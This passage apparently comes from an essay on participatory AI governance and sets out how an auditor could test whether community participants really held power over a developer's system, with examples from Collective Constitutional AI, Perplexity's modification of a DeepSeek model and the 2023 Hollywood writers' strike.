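4. The auditor compares the original plan, the participants' decisions and the system that the developer releases.

If participants rejected part of a developer's plan and the released system follows their decision, they probably had some power over it. The developer could fake this by recording an extreme plan and then pretending to give way, so an auditor would also need access to earlier internal documents.

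Step 3 guards against the agenda control that Bachrach and Baratz described. Moderators in Collective Constitutional AI removed statements that a constitution could not implement, such as one saying the AI should report illegal activity. This was sensible for the experiment, but the same rule would have removed a demand that Anthropic pay its raters more. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the process did not cover organisational or governance decisions.

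The auditor could also check whether participants can stop a release, withdraw their data later, or continue the work when research funding ends. A project could pass these checks without improving the system, since participants can make bad decisions too. For example, if a community demanded that the system hide information about divorce, a developer that refused would keep its power but might be right to refuse.

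Outsiders have sometimes changed AI systems, or the way companies use them, without being invited. Peter mentions that the US company Perplexity removed the censorship from a model made by the Chinese firm DeepSeek. Perplexity had engineers and money, and DeepSeek had released the model for others to modify. In 2023 Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. They had a strong union, and studios needed their work. A marginalised group without these advantages would probably need a legal right to refuse, or ownership of something the developer wants, such as recordings of its language.
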